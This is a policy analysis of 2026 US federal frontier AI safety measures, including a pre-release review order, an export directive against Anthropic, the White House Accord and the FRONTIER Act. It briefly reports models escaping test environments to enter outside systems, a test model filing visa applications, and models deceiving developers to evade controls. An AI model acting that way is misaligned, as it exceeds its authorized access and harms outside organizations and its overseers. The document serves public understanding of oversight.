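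The last stage is access. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is likely to qualify. If the model does qualify, the developer can let officials use it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The government therefore gets the model first, then selected defenders, then everyone else. Anthropic had already done something close to this with Mythos on its own initiative.

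This timetable favors the developer. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer five. Trump also did not specify how long the trusted partners should have the model before the public gets it, or what happens if testers find something alarming near the end of the review. And because the review period is tied to a planned release, a model that a developer uses only for its own research does not trigger it.

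In section 3(c), Trump wrote that nothing "in this section" should be read as authorizing a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use section 3 as a source of licensing power, but the clause does not forbid them to require a license under another law. Section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have by statute. Ten days later the Commerce Department used such a statute against Anthropic.

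The Congressional Research Service says the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It expects developers that do take part to cooperate more closely with defense agencies, but also to face more probing questions about their training data, model design and test results. It sees the order as part of a broader shift from AI safety (making models behave according to human values) toward AI security (protection from threats such as cyberattacks).

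Biden's revoked order required companies to report their test results, including results on biological weapons and self-replication. Trump instead invites companies to hand over their models so the government can run its own tests. Those tests provide better evidence than a company's own account of its model, but they cover fewer risks and only the models of companies that accept.

On 5 June, Trump issued a related directive on the government's use of AI, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11). It requires national security agencies' AI systems to be controllable, but its main purpose is to speed up adoption by making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". It also directs the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help industry secure its data centers and advanced AI technology. According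 to the Congressional Research Service, this help could include shared intelligence and joint testing. A thief who copied a model's weights would bypass every control on its release, so this work matters for preventing misuse as well as for competing with China.

### The framework that was due in August

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework with developers. As of early December, the government has not published it.

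Some secrecy was inevitable because the benchmark is classified. But the framework also sets the terms on which companies and the government deal with each other, including how a company asks for a designation, who may use its model during the 30 days, and how officials protect its trade secrets. Trump did not order the agencies to keep those terms secret. Without seeing them, outsiders cannot judge whether the three weaknesses that the Congressional Research Service identified in July have turned out to matter.

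Officials may still be reviewing models, since companies and agencies can cooperate without a public framework. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation has described how OpenAI limited the release of a model at the government's request. But a company in that position has no published rule to cite if it thinks officials are asking for too much.

### The June export directive

The letter to Anthropic came on 12 June, well before the framework was due. The models it concerned, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were already in use, so it was too late to review them before release. Anthropic described the letter as an "export controls directive" that cited "national security authorities". The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, as Just Security points out, so what is known comes from Anthropic, unnamed officials and the press.

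The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and common to other models, while officials thought it serious enough that they asked for a pause before sending the letter. Both may have been right, because the same weakness is more dangerous in a model that is better at hacking, and so could have mattered much more in Mythos 5 than elsewhere. Officials did not explain publicly why they had singled out Anthropic, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor because its product had just gone offline. Outsiders cannot determine how serious the weakness was without the letter or the technical evidence.

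The likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act. According to Just Security, the power behind "is-informed" letters concerns activities that may contribute to developing weapons of mass destruction. The reported worry about Anthropic's models was hacking, and it is unclear how the department connected hacking to such weapons, if that was its reasoning.

The scope of the letter was also new. The letters to chip companies had concerned particular customers, but this one covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell these users from Americans, so the rule had the effect of a recall.

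Few people would have predicted this from the administration's record. The clause against mandatory licensing was then ten days old, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department had announced that it would rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, a set of export controls, saying it "would have stifled American innovation".

Some observers thought the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic, which had led to the supply chain designation in February, might explain the government's action. The evidence for this is circumstantial, consisting of that designation and the fact that the government singled out one company over a weakness that the company says others share. The government backed down quickly, which arguably fits a specific security concern better than a grudge.

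The government restored access in two steps. It exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff on 26 June, and a wider relaxation brought Fable 5 back by 30 June, eighteen days after the letter. Just Security notes that "is-informed" letters often lead to broader public restrictions, but after this one the government eased its restrictions instead.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the episode will affect companies' compliance with the June order. A developer might share its next model early so that officials are not alarmed after its release, or it might share less, concluding that officials who have seen more of a model have more reasons to restrict it.

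### The Accord

Over the summer, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organizations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. The concern in June had been that people would misuse a model. In these cases nobody had asked the models to attack outsiders, so the incidents were closer to loss of control, though on a small scale.

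The White House responded with a pledge. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation the official answer to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the pledge at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Meta was also among the companies that wanted a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

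Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The text takes up one page, with the signatures on another. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to "four layers of controls and auditing":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. The monitoring covers both training and deployment, and includes cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or otherwise enter technical systems in unintended ways.
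2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The arrangement resembles how large companies audit their accounts, with internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee of the board. But financial auditors check the books against accounting standards that someone else wrote. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards for AI safety, so for now an auditor would mostly check a company against its own rules.

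Unlike the June order, the first layer covers biological and chemical risks and applies during training, when the government may not yet know that a model exists. But none of the four layers gives the government access to any model, and the reports go to the company's own board.

The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, though both had accepted Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023. This leaves a gap, because each develops its own models and runs cloud services on which other companies build theirs.

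Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. He told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). However, the Accord also says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

Amodei and Sacks disagreed about what the Accord had achieved. Amodei, who has called for slower development, described it as only "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, according to Basu, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second and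 fourth layers are meant to solve this kind of problem, and one of the main disputes about the Accord is whether a promise can solve it.

The name of the Accord comes from another order that Trump signed that day. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Federal agencies must use the new term, and Trump called on Congress to write it into law. The change has no direct effect on safety, but it makes official documents easier to misread, because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, while the government's term also covers ordinary chatbots.

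### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump had said at the signing that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks as members.

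Trump's mission for the Force was to keep America ahead in AI and to "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans". He told it to consult religious organizations, consumers and public interest groups as well as AI companies. He also wanted a report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government's responsibility should be.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts the 120 days from that meeting, which would put the deadline in mid-February 2027. The members decided to ask the president's science advisers for a report on the dangers of AI. The advisers will look at cyber threats, including those to critical infrastructure, at biosecurity and other dual-use work,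 and at "model control and accountability". The last topic is the closest the administration has come to treating loss of control as a policy issue; the AI Action Plan had treated it as a research problem. According to a White House account of the meeting, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week its leaders sternly warned all AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.

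This would fill a gap in the National Policy Framework, since no federal policy had asked developers to report incidents routinely. But the Force's warning does not create a duty to report, and companies have to guess which incidents count, how many days they have to report them and what the fine is, all of which California's law specifies. Still, after June, companies know that the government can find a way to hurt them, and some will report for that reason alone.

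Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a separate working group on the Accord.

### The December and January deadlines

The Accord gave no dates. On 3 December, Clayton, his three vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, met the six companies to set some. The White House published the results that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

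By 31 December 2026 it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. Those controls should monitor models' alignment in critical areas and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) also lists roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, due the same day.

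By 31 January 2027 each company will have minimum internal standards for its controls. It will also "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance with the Accord.

The dates are progress because anyone can check on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But they are easier to meet than they sound, since a company can hire an auditor without giving it access to anything important. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will set its own minimum. The promise about the board committee is weaker than the others because it only commits a company to aim to hold a meeting, not to hold one. The News International also points out that the Accord is unclear about what happens if a company does not comply.

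The meeting followed recent AI discoveries in cryptography that raised fears about older encryption methods. The companies and the task force repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

### Which measures bind companies, and which risks they cover

The table sorts the measures by the force they have and the risks they address.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Voluntary or compulsory | Risks covered |
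|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | 5 May | Voluntary | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical, given CAISI's mandate |
| Order 14409, cyber defense | 2 June | Compulsory for federal agencies, voluntary for industry | Cyber |
| Order 14409, review before release | 2 June | Voluntary | Cyber |
| NSPM-11 | 5 June | Compulsory for national security agencies; reaches companies mainly as suppliers | Control of the government's own AI systems; security of data centers |
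| Export directive | 12 June, relaxed by 30 June | Compulsory, for one company | Cyber, through access by foreigners |
| The Accord | 29 September | Voluntary | Cyber, biological, chemical, and models entering systems in unintended ways |
| Incident reporting to the Super Intelligence Force | Planned in October | No legal duty so far | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems |

The export directive was the only measure that compelled a developer to do anything about a frontier model, and it lasted less than three weeks. Order 14409 has one other compulsory element. In section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the laws against such break-ins already existed, and they punish the attacker after the attack.

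The measures in the table mainly address cyber risk, understandably, because it has the best evidence and government agencies already know how to measure it and defend against it. Biological and chemical risks come up in CAISI's work and the Accord, but no measure from these months requires a developer to test for them. Loss of control is included in the Accord's first layer and in the report that the Force has commissioned. No measure in the table is aimed at AI that speeds up its own development. If a company noticed this, it would probably be through the monitoring during training that the Accord asks for, and the Accord would require it to tell only its own board.

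## The case for light federal rules

Most of these measures are voluntary partly because administration officials think binding rules would do more harm than good. Vice President JD Vance, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks have argued this publicly, and free-market groups such as the Abundance Institute and the Free State Foundation have supported them.

Kratsios and his allies oppose general rules for AI models that apply before a model has hurt anyone, but they do not want to abolish every rule. Kratsios has said that AI's benefits "will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation", as Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported, because people have to trust AI before they will adopt it widely.

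### Early rules may aim at the wrong dangers

Nobody can yet say with confidence which uses of AI will do serious harm. Legislators who write rules today must guess, and if they guess wrong, they burden useful products while missing the real danger. Laws are also hard to repeal. Congress should therefore wait until it can see a harm and then write a rule to fit it.

Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*. In *Congress Should Set One AI Standard Before It Is Too Late*, the advocacy group Alliance for the Future urges lawmakers to watch how AI affects society and then write laws based on "wisdom, not Hollywood movie scenarios or fear". In a speech in New Delhi, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI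 Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he said the world had left "abandoned" and "unrealized" for decades. The comparison is apt in one respect, because it is easy to overlook the benefits lost to too much caution, such as electricity from power plants that nobody built.

Recent history partly supports this argument. In 2023, the Biden White House used GPT-4 and Claude 2 as its reference point, and a statute that did the same would by now cover a great many ordinary products.

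But waiting is a good policy only if the first harms are small enough to recover from. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the legislators behind three state laws, described recent cases of AI agents hacking real companies as "a warning shot". Those legislators had also guessed the risks fairly well, since California's law already covered autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control when several companies' models entered outside systems in the summer of 2026.

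Defenders of waiting can answer that the government did act once it had evidence. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models because of their hacking abilities. That is how a wait-and-see policy should work, but it worked in this case because Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back. A company in more of a hurry could have released the model, and officials would then have gotten the same evidence from its release.

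### Fifty sets of rules are hardest on small companies

Even a small company has to pay a lawyer to read a law and someone to keep the records it requires. A company that sells AI online has customers in every state, so it may have to pay these costs for many different state laws. Google can afford that, but a start-up with ten employees often can't. Congress should therefore preempt state AI laws and set one undemanding national standard.

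*1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) counted a thousand AI bills in just over four months of 2025, or almost eight a day. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics expects a patchwork of state rules to impose substantial costs without achieving the consumer protection that motivates it (quoted in Reason, 2025). The Free State Foundation's *White House to Congress* (2026) called the White House's request for preemption "exactly what the moment calls for". Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee that Congress could learn from the precedent of a 1998 law that barred states from putting new taxes on internet access for three years (R Street Institute, *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'*).

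The number of bills overstates the problem because most bills never become law. The argument is also much weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. California's and New York's laws have revenue thresholds, so no ten-person start-up has to publish a safety plan in either state. When Kratsios explained the purpose of preemption, he gave the example of a New York proposal to stop AI from giving legal advice, according to TBPN Digest's *White House AI czar Michael Kratsios unveils first comprehensive national AI legislative* (2026). That proposal has little to do with catastrophic risk.

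Supporters of preemption can reply that the next state may not copy California, and that start-ups may pay some of the compliance cost through higher prices because they build their products on large companies' models. Both are fair reasons to have one federal safety standard instead of several state ones, but they do not show that the federal standard should be light.

### Falling behind China would itself be dangerous

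This argument assumes that China will build powerful AI whatever the United States does. Whoever leads will get new hacking abilities first, have the first chance to build defenses, and supply the models that other countries use. If American rules slow American companies down, a rival government will build the dangerous models instead, and rules meant to improve safety could leave Americans less safe.

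Vance said in September 2026, when asked about calls to pause AI development, that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" but also had to "stay ahead of the curve" in a long-term race with China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026). Sacks warned that public pessimism about AI could make America lose the race, Bove reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (2026).

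One difficulty comes from Kratsios's own speech in New Delhi, where he said that when competitor nations announce breakthroughs in frontier models, American companies "recognize the tell-tale signs of American innovation". If Chinese developers are copying American work, faster American progress also speeds up China's, and the lead depends on security as well as pace. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote in response to Vance's Paris speech that nobody in American politics wants China or Russia to be able to steal American AI easily. In *Emergency blog post*, Brundage named security requirements in federal contracts as one test of whether the administration was serious. Competition with China therefore supports rules that make models harder to steal, even though it weighs against rules that slow development.

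A further objection is that if either country lost control of a powerful system, people in both would suffer, and it would matter less who had built it. That would be a reason to negotiate. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), even though his summit with Xi Jinping made progress. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". A defender of that position could say that an agreement nobody can verify restrains only the country that keeps it. This is a serious reply, but it assumes that verification is impossible, and the two governments can't know that until they explore it.

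### Existing law already covers real harms

AI does harm when people use it for a task, such as approving a loan or reading a scan. Regulators already oversee lending and medicine, and their staff know those fields better than a new AI agency would. Courts already make companies pay for defective products. If these institutions can handle the harms that actually occur, Congress does not need to create another one.

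Kratsios said in New Delhi that rules for particular sectors and uses are best for adoption, because companies can then expect future rules to build on current ones. According to IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*, he had told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that such rules could be necessary as well as viable, but would not define the "onerous" state laws that Trump's order had targeted.

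Vance relies on product liability and competition. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reported that, after the companies signed the Accord, he proposed to "try what has worked in the past" and "build it out from there" if that fails. The *Washington Post*'s editors reasoned similarly about the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, they preferred "lab leak" to "escape" because it puts responsibility on the people who failed to prevent the incident.

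Supporters of relying on competition argue that customers will leave a company whose products fail them. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told a House subcommittee that the AI industry has plenty of competition (*The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, 2025). The Free State Foundation liked the National Policy Framework but faulted the White House for not making market competition an explicit goal.

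Liability and competition work best when the person harmed is a customer or can sue. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would mostly not be the developer's customers, so those customers might have no reason to leave. A court also cannot collect more in damages than the company owns. If a disaster that killed a thousand people would bankrupt a developer, it has no further financial reason to avoid one that would kill a million. Competition also gives each company a reason to test for less time than its rivals.

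The administration has also weakened its own argument. Product liability is mostly state law, and the National Policy Framework's limit on penalties for third-party misuse could, depending on how Congress wrote it, protect developers in the same cases where Vance expects liability to make them careful. Officials could reply that the Framework preserves general laws, and that people usually blame a burglar instead of the company that made the crowbar. That is reasonable for ordinary crime but less persuasive when a model supplies most of the skill a crime requires. Vance's plan to add rules after a failure also depends on the country being able to withstand that failure.

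### Developers know most and can move fastest

Frontier AI developers understand their models better than anyone in Congress does, and they can change their practices within weeks. A statute takes years and may be out of date when it takes effect. So the government should get developers to make public commitments and hold them to those commitments.

The argument about speed is strong. Congress has still not passed a preemption statute, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor first signed it. But the Accord's first deadlines fall about three months after its signing. Companies also have a commercial reason to comply. At the signing, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that "safety is how trust is earned", according to Basu.

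If officials trust the developers' expertise, however, they also have to consider what developers say about regulation and risk. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that the company wanted "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and would support state laws until Congress acted. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reported. Companies selling shares have a strong incentive to play down risks, though securities law also gives them a reason to disclose the worst cases.

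Vance answers that developers should take responsibility for their products instead of asking the government to impose rules on them. He also suspects their motives.

### Incumbents and free speech

In Paris, Vance said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation often "already have an incumbent advantage in the market". He said politicians should ask who benefits when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, according to a transcript in From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*. He made the point again in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned about the risks of AI, saying that frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

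Regulatory capture is real, and a large company can gain from a costly rule if the rule costs its smaller rivals more. But if an incumbent's support discredits a policy, it equally discredits light rules such as the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which Meta and Microsoft wanted, and the Accord, which Meta's chief executive drafted. It is more useful to look at what a rule requires and of whom. A licensing system with high fixed costs could well protect OpenAI from start-ups, whereas a duty that applies only to the largest developers would favor the start-ups.

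The camp also worries about speech, because officials who can decide which model outputs are dangerous may come to include opinions they dislike. Kratsios warned in New Delhi that policies adopted in the name of safety increase the danger of "tyrannical control". Much of Vance's concern is about the companies themselves. In a speech on 1 December 2026, he described the creators of nearly every powerful model as very secular and very progressive, and urged Congress to pass free speech protections, according to Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama* (2026), a summary of news coverage.

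Rules on frontier safety can mostly avoid this problem. A legal duty to report that a model broke into a hospital's network does not require anyone to judge the model's politics. Defenders of light rules can reply that an agency with power over a company's releases can use that power as leverage for other purposes, whatever the statute says. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes this fear more than hypothetical. But a lack of published rules did not protect Anthropic, whose models went offline because of a private letter. Sunil reports Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Someone who fears political control of AI should worry more about that view than about a statute with fixed criteria and a right of appeal.

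### How the camp has divided and moved

Supporters of light rules disagree about how light they should be. Sacks was among those who objected to the version of the June order that Trump had planned to sign in May, according to Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. This account is second-hand, but it fits what Sacks was saying publicly at the time. Trump's own officials had drafted that version, which included a longer review. People who agreed about almost everything else seem to have split over AI's hacking ability, because a dangerous release affects those who protect government networks more directly than it affects investors.

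Republicans in Congress also disagree about preemption. Reason reports that Senator Josh Hawley introduced four bills in 2025 to regulate AI strictly, and he and Marsha Blackburn opposed a stand-alone preemption law. Like Vance, both distrust large technology companies, but they conclude that states should be free to regulate them.

Trump and Vance have differed at least in tone. On 14 September 2026, Vance told reporters that there are "obviously risks to AI" and that Congress and the White House should agree on any rules so that the rules would last. The same day, Trump dismissed recent concerns about AI as a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026).

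The camp's public position has moved since Vance's speech in Paris. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a vision of "permissionless innovation", the freedom to build and release new technology without asking anyone first. Even then, Vance said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", as The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) reported. On the same trip he compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which is dangerous "in the wrong hands".

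By the time of the Accord, he was calling cyberattacks the most obvious harmful use of frontier models and saying that regulations "can actually make us safer" if lawmakers write them carefully. This was a change from Paris, where he had presented regulation mainly as a threat to the industry.

Vance has changed his position much less on loss of control. His sword comparison and his concern about hackers are both about misuse. After the Accord he mentioned "Skynet", the fictional AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and said that this was "just not gonna happen". He made this prediction weeks after companies had disclosed the summer's break-ins by their own models. Those incidents were far from Skynet, and careless testing explains much of what happened. Still, the Accord he was celebrating calls for companies to prevent such behavior. It also leaves open the possibility that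 its steps will one day become law, but contains no test for deciding when they should.

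## The case for a narrow federal safety law

Some people share Kratsios's dislike of fifty state rulebooks and of a general AI regulator, but think Congress should now impose a few binding safety duties on the handful of companies that train frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of such a law, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026 and introduced a second version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Under both, states would give up power over how companies develop AI models, and in return federal law would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, submit to outside audits and report serious incidents.

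Both sponsors had to shift their positions to back the bill. Obernolte had supported the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, while Trahan had wanted stronger oversight. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary by Charlie Bullock of LawAI, Mythos's hacking ability persuaded Trahan to sign on.

### Why a federal statute

Obernolte and Trahan credit California, New York and Illinois with serious work on frontier safety. But they argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that protections "that depend on your zip code are not enough", because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. This is not their best argument, because a safety plan that a company publishes to satisfy California is online for everyone to read, and the company usually sells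 the same model in other states.

A better argument, from Bullock, is that states lack the staff and legal authority to make these duties meaningful. He gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a minimal safety plan. California has no realistic way to demand a fuller one. A federal agency with power to write regulations could set a minimum standard. Illinois has gone further than California by requiring outside audits, but the companies pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete to be the least demanding. Federal officials could license auditors and revoke the licenses of those who approve everything.

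He also thinks the government needs practice. If AI becomes a grave security problem within ten years, or even two, the federal government will have to handle it, and it can't build a competent regulator in a few months. So he would start building one now, even if its duties are modest.

The June shutdown of Anthropic's models gave supporters another reason to want a narrow federal law. Officials had to improvise with export law, and the company got no hearing. Bullock expects this to happen again unless Congress sets up a proper procedure. That argument ought to appeal to people who distrust regulators, and it has won over some of them. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Trahan's office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the FRONTIER Act "light-touch" and praises it for affecting only a few companies.

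### The Great American AI Act

The June draft ran to 269 pages and covered much besides frontier risk, including layoff notices and AI lessons in schools. Its safety provisions borrowed heavily from SB 53, including the computing and revenue thresholds, the duty to publish and follow a safety plan, and the deadlines for reporting incidents. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

The draft went beyond California's law mainly on auditing. A *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office explains that every large developer would hire an "independent verification organization", a private body that CAISI licenses. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that these checks would happen every six months.

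CAISI would have become something close to a regulator, with a statutory basis and $100 million a year through 2029. Its current appropriation is $15 million, according to Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on the draft.

Bullock found two gaps in these provisions. They would protect employees from retaliation only for reporting a violation of federal law. Someone who warned the government about a dangerous but legal experiment would not be protected, and that case is more likely in a field with so few laws. The draft also didn't make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. A company that hired its auditor on time and opened its files might be free to ignore the findings.

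Bullock's main complaint was about preemption. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, and it defined development to include training, fine-tuning and testing before release. Laws on how people use AI would survive, as would general laws and common-law claims such as product liability. But companies can comply with many rules about use only by changing how they train their models. Bullock points to *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same logic, a state law on what chatbots may say to children might count as a rule on training. He thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against building AI to produce child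 sexual abuse material, and concluded that it would do more harm than good as written.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors took comments for seven weeks, then cut the draft down to its frontier provisions and rewrote them. They introduced the resulting bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party.

Its duties come in three tiers. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It must also report critical incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. These include stolen model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The June draft had left out the last of these.

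A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also write a safety plan that meets federal minimum requirements, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check each year that it has done so. The spending test identifies companies that spend heavily long before they earn much, but a company must also meet the revenue test, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier.

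Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The middle tier's auditors need no license, but they must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted practices. This wording is nearly identical to the Illinois standard that Bullock considers too vague to work.

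A verifier reports at least every six months to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The company can be fined for missing these steps or for misleading officials, but the bill does not explicitly require it to carry out the recommendations. The bill therefore only partly answers Bullock's question about the June draft, by giving a federal official a written record when a company disregards its verifier.

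Verifiers apply an unusual standard, under which precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody knows how to quantify either reliably, so a verifier who thinks a model might cure diseases could accept a good deal of danger.

The most important addition would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The bill defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as SB 53. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

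The table sets the two texts side by side.

| | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety plan | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
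| Outside audits | Licensed auditors for all large developers | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; licensed verifiers for very large ones |
| Federal agency | CAISI, with $100 million a year | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Highest fine | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
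| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations of federal AI law | Nothing |
| State laws overridden | Those specifically regulating model development | Those on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | No end date |

The rewrite also dropped the whistleblower section and CAISI, along with CAISI's budget. The new under secretary could charge fees to cover the cost of registering developers, but the bill authorizes no money for the rest of the office's work. That fits poorly with the argument about building federal capacity, because an office that has to write three sets of regulations in 180 days and judge the competence of private verifiers will need highly paid staff.

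### Internal deployment and automated AI research

The FRONTIER Act places more weight on internal deployment than anything the White House has published. A large developer must explain in its safety plan how it decides whether to use a model internally, and must send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from such use every three months. Verifiers must also examine internal use. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a supporter quoted by Trahan's office, considers this visibility into internal deployment one of the bill's main attractions.

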